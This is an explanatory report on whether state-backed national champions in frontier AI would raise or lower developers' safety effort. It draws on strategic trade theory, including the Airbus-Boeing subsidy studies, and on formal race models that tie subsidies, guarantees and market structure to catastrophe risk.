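# How state-backed national champions would affect safety competition in frontier AI

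## National champions, state backing and the question of safety

A national champion is a firm that a government favours over others because it wants that firm to lead, or at least survive, in world markets. Past champions include steelmakers, computer makers, aircraft makers and energy companies. Governments have recently begun to offer money, contracts and protection to frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. In July 2026 OpenAI was in preliminary talks about a US government stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). AI systems can harm people who neither build nor buy them, and developers spend something to prevent that. Whether a government's favour would make them spend more or less depends a good deal on the form it takes.

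In *A Policy for Industrial Champions*, a European Commission staff paper, Maincent and Navarro (2006) complained that no advocate of national champions had defined the term clearly. It could mean a large firm, a successful firm of any size, or a strong position in some industry that a government considers essential. They also distinguished help for firms that a government considers strategic from help for "lame ducks", big ailing companies whose collapse would cost many jobs. The definition above covers both, since either kind of firm has reason to expect the state to keep it from failing.

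### Champions, contractors and state firms

A national champion is a firm that the government wants to win and will bend other policies to help. Subsidy alone does not make a firm a champion, because subsidies are common. In a study of large manufacturers that the Hinrich Foundation summarises, fewer than 3% of the firms received no subsidy in any year, and around half received some kind of support in every year with data. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the proceedings of a meeting of competition officials, describes an example of a champion. In 1968 the British government used research and development subsidies to bring several domestic computer makers together into one firm, ICL, without having to take the companies over.

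A state-owned firm is one that belongs to the government. In 1967 the same British government bought the country's fourteen largest steel companies and merged them into the British Steel Corporation. British Steel was also meant to be a champion, so the categories overlap, but many state-owned firms, such as city waterworks, don't compete in a world market.

An ordinary contractor sells to the government on agreed terms and can lose the business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was in that position with the US military, and its relations with Washington were sometimes strained. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs*, Anthropic put Claude into classified systems but ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back. On July 1, 2026, the Commerce Department lifted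 export controls that it had imposed on Anthropic's latest models only days before, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

In a nationalised project, the government takes over the work and directs it. In the Manhattan Project, for example, the US Army ran the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and private companies worked to its orders. Bruce Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes something similar for AI, with failed developers becoming national laboratories under democratic control. The difference matters for safety because a nationalised project has no private shareholders who gain from taking risks. A private champion's shareholders keep much of the gain, while the public may bear part of the loss.

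It is not always clear whether a firm is a national champion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, raised its first outside money in June 2026 and that its founder put in a controlling share himself. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions have also invested, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in The Wire China while China's national AI fund was reportedly still finalising its investment, thinks it naive to see this as the making of a champion. She argues that Beijing is supporting a whole ecosystem and wants DeepSeek's models to run well on Chinese chips to create demand for those chips. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) classes China's approach as "state-corporate fusion", in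 which a government works through investment funds and state-owned enterprises and shapes its rules to suit them. Either way, the state can have a great deal of influence over a developer without having chosen it as its champion.

### Why safety effort can fall short without any state

Safety effort is the money, computing power and time that a developer spends on lowering the chance that its systems cause harm. An example with invented figures shows why a purely private developer may spend too little on it.

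Suppose a developer has finished a model and could test it for one more month. The month would cost $10 million and cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. An accident would do $2 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $600 million through lawsuits and lost customers, and outsiders would bear the rest. For everyone together, the month is worth 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, which is four times its cost. For the developer it is worth 2% of $600 million, or $12 million, so the developer still gains by testing, but only by $2 million.

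If the developer has a rival, the delay may also lower its chance of being first. If that chance falls by one percentage point and being first is worth $1 billion, waiting costs another $10 million. Testing then costs $20 million and brings in $12 million, so the developer releases the model untested.

In symbols, the developer tests when

Δq × L > c + Δp × V

where Δq is the fall in the chance of an accident, L the developer's own loss if one happens, c the direct cost of the testing, Δp the chance of being first that the delay gives away, and V the prize for being first. The public would want to add the outsiders' harm to L. It would also mostly ignore the last term, because when one developer loses the race another wins it. (Only mostly: a month without a useful product is a cost to somebody.)

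The last term is probably large in AI. Schneier points out that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, once a newer model appears, so developers have very little time to earn the money back. A month's delay uses up much of that time.

### What each form of backing changes

State backing is any government support to a firm: share ownership, cheap loans, grants, guarantees, purchases of its products, or protection from rivals and rules. These forms affect different parts of the developer's incentives, and some affect several.

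A lump-sum grant that the developer can spend as it likes leaves the comparison at $20 million against $12 million, although it could help a developer too short of cash to test at all. A grant that pays for testing removes the $10 million bill, so the developer tests. A government that wants more safety effort therefore has to specify what the grant pays for.

Cheap loans also lower a firm's costs, though by less. If the firm repays only when the product sells, the lender bears part of the loss when it doesn't, which makes projects with a low chance of success more attractive to the firm.

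If the state promises $500 million of purchase contracts to whichever developer finishes first, the larger prize raises the cost of a month's delay from $10 million to $15 million and weakens the case for testing. Contracts promised to a favoured developer regardless of when it finishes do not add to the cost of delay. Contracts that go only to developers whose models pass a demanding test reward testing directly.

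A state can protect a firm from rivals by blocking a foreign takeover, arranging a merger or restricting imports. Protection raises what the firm can earn, and it can also remove the reason to hurry. With no rival close behind, the developer in the example loses nothing from the delay and goes back to testing. This is the best safety argument for having a champion, but it holds only while no foreign rival is near.

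Guarantees are the classic source of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. If the state would cover half of the developer's $600 million loss, the month of testing is worth only $6 million to the developer, so it skips the test even if it has no rival. The effect is weaker if a rescue would save the company but its managers would lose their jobs and its shareholders their money.

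A state guarantee can create moral hazard without being written down. Falck, Gollier and Woessmann concluded in *Industrial Policy for National Champions* (2011) that it is hard to make a general case for champions on purely economic grounds, and that politics best explains such policies. If that is right, a government will be embarrassed when a champion it has publicly backed fails, and lenders know this. In November 2025, after remarks by OpenAI's finance chief prompted talk of a financial backstop for AI companies, US officials ruled one out (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). But moral hazard depends on what managers and lenders expect the government to do in a crisis, and a denial made in good times may not change those expectations much.

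Protection from rules covers exemptions from competition law, waivers of liability and lenient safety approval. A liability waiver works like a guarantee, since it cuts L. Lenient approval instead removes a requirement. While a regulator insists on the month of testing, the developer must do it regardless of its private incentives. If the regulator stops insisting, whether the developer tests depends on those incentives.

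Shares are the hardest form of state backing to classify. They lower a firm's costs because the money need not be repaid, but they also mean that the government gains when the firm gains. Axios noted that a US stake would give the government a vested interest when it weighs whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Zhang, in The Wire China, expects a stake to make the government hesitate over antitrust and content rules too, and fears that it could make AI firms "too big to fail". Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, thinks a stake signals to investors that the government will steer contracts to the firm and keep it afloat. If he is right, shares bring other forms of backing with them. Evidence from other industries also suggests that different forms of backing come together. The OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State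 Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024) found that state enterprises receive relatively more subsidy than their private competitors and can also enjoy favourable treatment in competition rules and government purchasing.

Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* proposes separating public ownership from special treatment. Any public stake would come with a hard rule against antitrust immunity, liability waivers, preferential purchasing and protection from model-safety regulation. It is unclear whether a government would keep to such a rule once its own shares were falling.

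A government stake could also make a developer more careful. The US government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto plant shutdowns and some other decisions, and SiliconANGLE suggested that stakes in AI developers might let the White House regulate their research more actively. A government also answers to the people outside the company whom an accident would harm, so it has a reason to count harm that private shareholders leave out. The effect would largely depend on who in the government held the shares and what their superiors asked of them. For example, an official whose job is to grow a sovereign wealth fund has little reason to argue for longer testing.

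### Rivalry can push safety effort up

Safety competition is the way rivalry changes the rivals' safety efforts, which it can increase or reduce. In the example so far, adding a rival only made things worse.

Suppose the same developer's customers are hospitals and banks, which want to see test results before they buy. The month of testing still lowers its chance of winning the market by one percentage point, but a good report raises it by three. The net gain of two points is worth $20 million. With the $12 million from avoided accidents, testing brings in $32 million and costs $10 million. This developer would test even if it bore none of the damage from an accident, because its rival might test first.

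Competition can improve safety only if buyers can tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one and care about the difference. Buyers usually care only when they are at risk themselves, so this competition does little for strangers harmed by someone else's model. Its effect may also be limited in practice. Airbus and Boeing, for example, tend to avoid comparing safety records when they sell to airlines, although passengers plainly want safety.

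State backing can weaken this upward pressure too. A champion with assured government contracts has less need to win over a cautious hospital, but also less need to release a model a month before a rival. Which effect is larger depends on the market and the terms of the backing.

### Three questions, and why aircraft come up

State backing raises three questions about safety. The first is whether it changes a firm's risk appetite, meaning how much chance of serious loss or harm the firm accepts for a given gain. Guarantees and conditional loans affect this most directly. The second is whether a government goes easy on a firm it owns or has promoted when the firm's products need certification, which is testing and approval by someone other than the maker. The third is whether subsidies make a handful of rivals race faster, particularly when each has a different government behind it.

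Large aircraft are the usual comparison for frontier AI. Airbus and Boeing have dominated the market for big jets since the 1990s. A new model costs billions before the first sale, and each company has long accused the other of taking unfair state aid. A public regulator must approve a design before it carries passengers, and a government could put pressure on that process. Frontier AI also has few firms and huge upfront costs, and governments are becoming more involved. Government approval of AI models is much newer and less settled.

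Maincent and Navarro wrote that the targeted policies that succeeded in aerospace and high-speed trains do not transfer to new and rapidly changing sectors, which is a reason for caution about the comparison. They were writing about industrial success, but the point seems to apply to safety too. An airliner design can sell for decades, so a year's delay for safety work is painful but survivable, whereas a frontier model may have only months to earn back its cost.

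The more basic difficulty is that no frontier developer has yet been a full national champion for long. Stakes and funding rounds of the kind described above date from 2026, and the firms involved grew mainly on private money. Nobody has been able to observe how such a developer behaves over several generations of models while it expects a government to rescue it. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from economic theory, formal models of races, and state-backed firms such as aircraft makers, whose products differ from AI in ways that may matter.

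## Economic theory: why rival governments each subsidise one firm

Economists long objected to subsidising exporters because, in a market with many sellers, competition holds profits down to the normal return on capital, so the subsidy mostly lowers the price foreign buyers pay. In papers published in 1983 and 1985, James Brander and Barbara Spencer analysed markets with room for only a few sellers. Firms in these markets can earn more than the normal return for years, and a government that helps its own firm may shift some of that profit to it from a foreign rival. Economists call this strategic trade policy.

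### One subsidy and one aircraft

Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, illustrated the idea with a simple invented example. Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe could each build a 150-seat airliner, but the world market has room for only one. Each firm decides only whether to build. Neither America nor Europe buys the plane, so each side's interest is its own firm's profit minus any subsidy it pays. The numbers are profits above the normal return.

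| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

In Krugman's example, Boeing has a head start, so it can commit to building first. Airbus would lose 5 if it also built and make nothing if it stayed out, so it stays out and Boeing makes 100.

Suppose that before Boeing commits itself, Europe promises to pay Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus now earns 5 if Boeing also builds and 110 if it doesn't, so Airbus will build in either case. Boeing can see this, and it stays out rather than lose 5. Airbus makes 110, of which 10 comes from European taxpayers and 100 is the profit that Boeing would have made.

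Timing matters a great deal. If Europe makes its promise after Boeing has committed, Airbus still enters and earns 5, but Europe has spent 10 to achieve this. A government that starts backing a home AI developer today is probably closer to this case, because its foreign rivals have already spent their money and won't leave.

### When both governments pay

If America responds with a subsidy of 10 for Boeing, both firms build, and each country pays 10 so that its firm can earn 5. America would do better to let Europe win, which costs it nothing. In this example, each government gains from subsidising only if the other does not. A government that cares about jobs or about keeping a military supplier might subsidise its firm anyway.

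Governments have a stronger incentive to subsidise when the market has room for both firms. In Brander and Spencer's 1985 model, one firm in each of two countries sells the same product to buyers elsewhere. Each government first sets a subsidy per unit, and then each firm chooses how much to make.

In an example with invented figures, a plane costs $40 million to build and sells for $100 million minus $1 million for every plane the two firms sell in total. Without subsidies, each firm builds 20 planes, the price is $60 million, and each side earns $400 million. If Europe alone pays Airbus $12 million a plane, Airbus builds 28, Boeing cuts back to 16, and the price falls to $56 million. The table gives each side's gain in millions of dollars after paying for its subsidy.

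| | Europe pays nothing | Europe pays $12m a plane |
|---|---|---|
| **America pays nothing** | 400 each | America 256, Europe 448 |
| **America pays $12m a plane** | America 448, Europe 256 | 288 each |

America does better by paying whether or not Europe pays. It gets 448 instead of 400 if Europe doesn't pay, and 288 instead of 256 if Europe does. Europe faces the same choice, so both pay and each gets 288, when each could have had 400. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. It helps to explain why such subsidies last, since a government that stops first drops from 288 to 256.

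Airbus could have announced 28 planes without any subsidy, but Boeing would have had no reason to believe it, because if Boeing had cut back to 16, Airbus's most profitable output would have been only 22. The subsidy makes 28 the most profitable output for Airbus, and Boeing cuts back because it knows this.

Taxpayers lose from this contest, while buyers and firms gain. When both governments pay subsidies, the price falls to $52 million and each firm makes $576 million, including the subsidy, instead of $400 million.

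Spencer and Brander, in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, applied similar reasoning to research subsidies, which are closer to the help that aircraft makers and AI developers receive. Each country again has a reason to subsidise, and the producing countries are jointly worse off as a result. Krugman thought European telephone equipment was a real case of the same trap. State-owned telephone companies bought from home suppliers, each country tried to be largely self-sufficient, and no supplier grew large enough to bring its costs down.

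A government may also back a home firm because other firms learn from its research. Krugman accepts this reason but notes that it creates a conflict between countries only if the knowledge stays at home. Knowledge that passes through personal contact, as in Silicon Valley, is more likely to stay local than knowledge a foreign rival can gain by taking a product apart. AI has some of both, since researchers cluster in a few cities but rivals can study a released model from anywhere.

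### Why economists distrust the advice

Brander and Spencer's result depends on how the firms compete. If they instead set prices and then build whatever customers order, a subsidy leads Airbus to cut its price, Boeing cuts its own in reply, and much of the subsidy goes to the buyers. In *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986), Eaton and Grossman showed that the best policy under price competition is generally a tax on the home firm. The tax leads the firm to raise its price, and its rival then finds it profitable to charge more as well. Without the tax, the firm would not raise its price that far, because it could earn more by undercutting its rival if the rival's price stayed the same. They also found that free trade is best if each firm correctly foresees how its rival will respond.

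A government would therefore need to know which kind of competition it faces, and Bian, Head and Orr point out that this isn't obvious. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001) found mixed evidence for aircraft. Big discounts suggest competition on price, but a maker whose factories are full can't win more sales by cutting its price. Frontier AI looks just as hard to classify. Developers cut prices, but they also commit to computing capacity long before they sell its use.

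Krugman's own first objection is that governments may lack the information they need. The subsidy works in his example because Europe knows every number in the table. Suppose officials have misjudged Boeing's costs, and Boeing would earn 5 even when both firms build. Boeing then stays in the market, Airbus earns 5, and the subsidy has cost Europe 10. Krugman also argued that economists have no reliable model of how a few large firms behave towards one another, so officials can't rely on one to choose a subsidy.

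He also doubted that the extra profit would remain. If a market has room for four or five firms, competition among them removes most of it, and the subsidy ends up benefiting foreign customers. This objection may apply to frontier AI more than to airliners, because AI has more than two serious competitors. Subsidies also draw skilled people and materials away from other industries, where they may have been more useful, though Krugman thought economists should not press this point too hard.

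Krugman gave more weight to lobbying. The gains from a subsidy go to a small group that knows what it is getting, while the costs are spread over people who hardly notice them. In the invented example above, the subsidy contest leaves each country $112 million worse off overall but makes each firm $176 million richer, so neither firm has a reason to ask for the subsidies to end. He concluded that free trade was still a sensible rule of thumb, mainly because governments can agree on a simple rule and use it to turn lobbyists away.

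### What the subsidies did in aircraft

Both sides of the argument over industrial policy cite Airbus. Adam Posen of the Peterson Institute for International Economics used its conflict with Boeing to argue against subsidies, and American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, accused him of revisionism. Several economists have tried to measure the subsidies' effects.

*Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) models the rivalry between the A300, Airbus's first plane, and its closest competitor, the Boeing 767. In the model, each firm chooses how many planes to sell each year. Developing a plane costs $1.5 billion, and building one gets cheaper with practice. Each 1% rise in the total built so far cuts the cost of the next plane by 0.2%. Airbus pays for development in 1974 and starts selling in 1979, and Boeing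 enters in 1982.

Nobody had published the size of Airbus's subsidy, so Baldwin and Krugman had to infer it. European governments had lent Airbus money that it would repay only out of profits, so they treated the governments as owners who would accept a lower return than private investors. They adjusted that return and Airbus's and Boeing's building costs until the model roughly matched the market of 1984, when a plane cost about $50 million and Airbus had just under 40% of sales. In the model, Airbus lost money even when its owners asked for no return. With a 5% interest rate, the loss was $1.47 billion in 1974 dollars. They used this loss as their estimate of the subsidy, which was far below the $10 billion to $12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested.

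Finally they took Airbus out of the model and ran it again. The table shows what its presence changed, in billions of 1974 dollars.

| | Europe | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gain from lower prices | +1.43 | +2.30 | +1.81 |
| Subsidy cost or lost Boeing profit | −1.47 | −5.28 | 0 |
| Net effect | −0.04 | −2.98 | +1.81 |

Boeing lost heavily, and buyers everywhere gained. Europe roughly broke even because its airlines and passengers paid less. Without Airbus, Boeing would have charged about 40% more. Unlike in Krugman's example, the subsidy did not keep Boeing out of the market, and Airbus captured no extra profit. Baldwin and Krugman called the project "a beggar-thy-neighbor and beggar-thyself policy for Europe".

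The result for Europe is sensitive to the interest rate. At 3% instead of 5%, Europe gains about half a billion dollars, and at 10% it loses almost $0.9 billion. The result also depends on how strongly airlines respond to price. If they respond weakly, the subsidy falls to about $0.3 billion and European buyers gain nearly $2 billion. The American loss is more robust, appearing in every version of the model that lets airlines postpone their purchases.

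Two economists who commented on the study in the same volume found larger problems. Richard Harris objected that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the subsidy from their own model and assumed Boeing received none, despite its military business. He added that a subsidised newcomer could set off a wasteful research race. Catherine Mann pointed out that if Airbus had stayed away, McDonnell Douglas might have built a rival plane. In that case Airbus helped buyers less, and harmed Boeing less, than the table suggests.

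Damien Neven and Paul Seabright also used a calibrated simulation, a model whose numbers researchers choose to fit the real market, to study the question in *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case* (1995). Irwin and Pavcnik describe such simulations as tracing Airbus's effect on its rivals' costs and profits and on buyers. The rivals' costs matter because each sale Airbus makes leaves Boeing with less practice at building planes. Boeing's planes then cost more to build, which can offset part of what buyers gain from having a second seller.

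Irwin and Pavcnik used actual prices. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit aid to their aircraft makers. If subsidies had been holding prices down, prices should then have risen. Some of the aid had certainly gone to production. Gernot Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, describes a German guarantee against a weak dollar that was to pay German Airbus about 240 million marks in 1990. Such a payment lowers the maker's cost of each extra sale, so removing it should raise prices.

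They compared the prices of the same aircraft models before and after the agreement, from 1985 to 1998, controlling for factors such as oil prices and economic growth. Prices rose by between 3.7% and 9.4%, depending on the other controls. They found no evidence that Airbus's prices rose more than Boeing's. They also estimated demand for wide-body planes from sales between 1969 and 1998, and calculated that a 5% rise in building costs would raise prices by about 4%. The price rise is therefore consistent with a modest cut in subsidies, with airlines paying for most of it and taxpayers presumably saving money.

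This evidence is weaker than it may look. The 3.7% figure comes from the estimate with the most controls and is only marginally significant. Many things changed in aviation after 1992, and Irwin and Pavcnik say they can never truly isolate the agreement's effect. No public figures show how far the subsidies fell.

Their estimates also show that a few firms can compete hard. If building costs don't fall with practice, the makers' margin on wide-body planes shrank from 36% of the price in the early 1970s to 15% in the late 1990s, even though Lockheed and then McDonnell Douglas dropped out. If costs fall with practice at the rate industry sources suggest, the margin was about 1% by the late 1990s. Irwin and Pavcnik don't attribute the whole decline to Airbus, since growth in the number of models and used planes probably played a part.

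Margins that thin might tempt a firm to save on testing, but these studies can't show whether they do, because none of them includes accidents. The firms choose prices, output or research spending. In Irwin and Pavcnik's estimates, airlines choose planes by price, range, seats and take-off weight, and anything else they care about, including safety, goes into a single term for unobserved quality. A firm that skimped on testing would look like a firm with lower costs. Working out whether a subsidy makes firms more or less careful requires a different kind of model, one that includes a chance of disaster. Strategic trade theory explains well why rival governments each back a firm and why neither wants to stop first, but it doesn't explain how carefully those firms build.

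## Race models: what a subsidy does to safety effort

Race models add a chance of disaster to the contest between firms. Each developer splits its resources between getting ahead and being careful, and this split can change with the number of rivals, the size of the prize or the cost of inputs. A subsidy changes at least one of these.

### Why the value of being first weakens care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that started this literature. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus precaution, finishes first. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

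A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, all n teams choose the same precaution, and the probability of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 67% for three. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. State backing could easily push enmity the other way. A private firm that loses to a foreign rival loses money, while its government may see the rival's success as a threat to national security.

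When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precaution instead equals its lead divided by e, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and overtake. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes a precaution of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues did not study subsidies, but their formula suggests that aid helping the runner-up close the gap to 0.1 would raise the risk to 90%, while aid that widens the gap would lower it.

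### Cheaper computing for every firm

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled subsidies directly. Their firms buy computing power at a price r per unit and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is a firm's performance and X_p is the computing power it uses for performance. Similarly, s is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster, and X_s is the computing power it uses for safety. For example, s = 9 means a nine in ten chance of avoiding a disaster. B and A measure how productive the firm is at performance and safety, respectively, and the exponents β and α are the corresponding compute elasticities. If β is 0.5, using 1% more computing power for performance raises performance by about 0.5%.

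The remaining symbol, θ, is the safety-performance trade-off, or how much costlier a system becomes to keep safe as it becomes more capable. A 1% rise in performance lowers the safety odds by about θ%. θ can be close to zero or even negative if a product sells only when it is safe, as Jensen and colleagues expect of self-driving cars.

A firm's chance of winning, q, is its performance divided by the total performance of all firms. The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster. In that case nobody gets the prize and each firm pays a cost d. A firm therefore maximises

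u = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

where σ is the probability that no disaster happens. In the main version any firm can cause one, and in a second version only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of values, mostly with two firms.

Their first finding is that if the firms are identical, making computing cheaper for all of them lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose, for example, that the elasticities α and β are both 0.5 and that cheaper computing leads a firm to double what it spends on performance and on safety. The safety odds then change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16%, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 7.6 to 1. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19%. The firm may also change how it divides its computing power between performance and safety, but that did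 not reverse the result in the computed cases.

If America and China had equal champions and each paid half of its champion's computing bill, neither champion would gain on the other, and both would face a lower price for computing. Safety would then improve only if the extra computing power advanced safety work by more than it increased the danger of the systems. Whether that happens depends on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at a similar rate with size. This hints that α and β are close, but it gives no value for θ.

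### A subsidy for one firm

When only one firm gets cheaper computing, the effect on safety depends heavily on the size of the subsidy. Unless θ is low, safety first falls as the firm's price drops, for much the same reason as when every firm's price drops. As the price falls further, safety rises and approaches certainty, because the favoured firm is so far ahead of its rival that it can spend its cheap computing power on safety without risking the prize.

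This is the argument for a single dominant champion, but Jensen and colleagues attach conditions to it. The value of the prize must be fixed. A champion that values extra performance for its own sake, perhaps because its government wants the strongest possible military systems, may keep spending on it even without a rival. A disaster must also harm the firms in some way beyond the loss of the prize, presumably because a firm with no hope of winning would otherwise have no reason to be careful.

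Another difficulty is that a foreign government can respond with its own subsidy, as strategic trade theory predicts it will. A government could make the gap between two domestic firms as wide as it liked, but trying to create one dominant champion against a subsidized foreign rival may produce two equal champions with cheaper computing.

A government that can afford only a modest subsidy has to choose which firm to help. Jensen and colleagues modeled two firms, one of which turns computing power into performance twice as well as the other, and let the government halve the price of computing power for one of them. With a high θ, helping the stronger firm was better for safety than helping the weaker one, because a wider lead took some competitive pressure off the stronger firm. With a low θ, helping the weaker firm was better if either firm could cause a disaster, because a wider gap pushed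 the weaker firm to cut corners on safety. At the highest values of θ, giving no subsidy was best.

Subsidizing the more careful firm instead can also lower safety. Suppose one firm thinks safety is hard to achieve and its competitor thinks it is easy. Where only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the worried firm is the better choice if its competitor is wildly overconfident. If their views differ only somewhat, subsidizing the worried firm often lowers safety.

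Jensen and colleagues got a similar result when they defined a careful firm as one that expects to lose more in a disaster. In one of their examples, the careful firm expects twice the loss that the reckless firm does, and subsidising the reckless firm produces more safety than subsidising the careful one at every value of θ. This is because the reckless firm responds strongly to pressure. If the careful firm gets ahead, the reckless one cuts its precautions to keep up, and the careful firm may be unable to make up for this. If the reckless firm gets ahead, it races a little less hard, and the careful one does not sacrifice much safety to catch it. But when they made safety much easier to produce and performance harder, subsidising the careful firm was better at high values of θ.

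A government that chooses a champion for its good safety record therefore needs to know how the champion's rivals will react, as well as how careful the champion is. The model's results are least reassuring for moderate subsidies, and most national subsidies are probably moderate.

### How many champions, and what they stand to win

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the effect of market structure. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, spends 5% on safety, and uses the rest to serve customers.

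A lab that moves faster reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge, which raises the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. Delay makes the takeoff safer, and a lab will accept one more month of it if the month reduces the danger by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later. The rate r is multiplied by N because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ (e ≈ 2.718). N − 1 is the number of rivals a lab can take the prize from. π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner as a prize, while the labs keep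 the rest whoever wins.

Gan's baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. (These are percentages of cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when small.) The labs put half their computing power into capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

If a common rule sets one pace for every lab, one of the labs wins the prize whatever the pace, and the labs together take all of the danger into account. The hurdle then drops to 0.25%, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

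A merger of three labs into two national champions shows how much the prize matters. Gan calculated the first two rows of the table below. The third row applies the same formula to a case not in the paper.

| | Share going to the winner (π) | Hurdle, % a month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 0.5 | 8.3 | 75% |
| Two labs, same prize | 0.6 | 5.0 | 53% |
| Two champions, the prize is nearly everything | 1 | 8.0 | about 73% |

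In the second row, the prize is still three times what each lab keeps regardless of the outcome, but it makes up a larger share of the total because there are only two labs. The merger still lowers the hurdle because each lab has one rival instead of two and takes half the danger into account instead of a third.

The third row supposes that state prestige, military contracts and political support all go to the winner. The hurdle then rises to 8% (0.5% plus 7.5%), and nearly all the benefit of the merger disappears. The 73% risk is an estimate from nearby cases in Gan's tests, where a hurdle of 6.8% gives a risk of 66% and a hurdle of 8.3% gives 75%. State backing could also raise κ by making an early arrival matter more. If κ rose from 0.075 to about 0.078, the two champions in the third row would be in as much of a hurry as the original three labs.

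Backing can also lower the hurdle. Suppose each government promises its champion an income whether or not it wins, and this doubles what a lab keeps without the prize. The formula then gives π = 0.43 and a hurdle of 3.7%. With a single champion and no rivals worldwide, the hurdle is 0.25%, the same as under the common rule.

The benefit of a merger also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan's baseline assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, two labs face a hurdle of 7.5% rather than 5.0%, and the hurdle rises to 12% if the prize is worth nearly everything. Total risk still falls because there is one fewer dangerous project, but the remaining two labs hardly slow down or even speed up.

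Gan also assumes that a merged lab has no more computing power than each lab had before. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead study an industry with a fixed pool of resources. They too find that more firms mean more risk, because each firm spends a larger share on speed. In their model, a firm expects to gain from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect to lose but race anyway, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them just as much as their own.

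Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race in this model, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and capability. This is close to a policy of national champions, but it depends on there being few enough firms worldwide, and a country can merge only its own.

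Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public project putting safety before speed can help in some circumstances, partly because private rivals may become more cautious. In Gan's model, for example, if one of the three labs adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

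### When the state covers part of the loss

None of these models includes a bailout, but one can be added to Gan's. Suppose a government would replace half of the value its lab lost in a catastrophe. The lab then weighs the danger at most half as heavily as before, so its hurdle at least doubles. With two labs and the original prize, the hurdle rises from 5.0% to at least 10%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to about 80%, which is higher than with three labs and no bailout.

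In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same change doubles the teams' enmity, because a disaster is now only half as bad compared with losing. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 would take full precautions without the guarantee but run a 50% risk of disaster with it.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models the race as a choice between investing now and waiting. In the model, the race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and Tan derives the minimum private liability that makes waiting worthwhile again. A state guarantee could push a developer's liability below that minimum.

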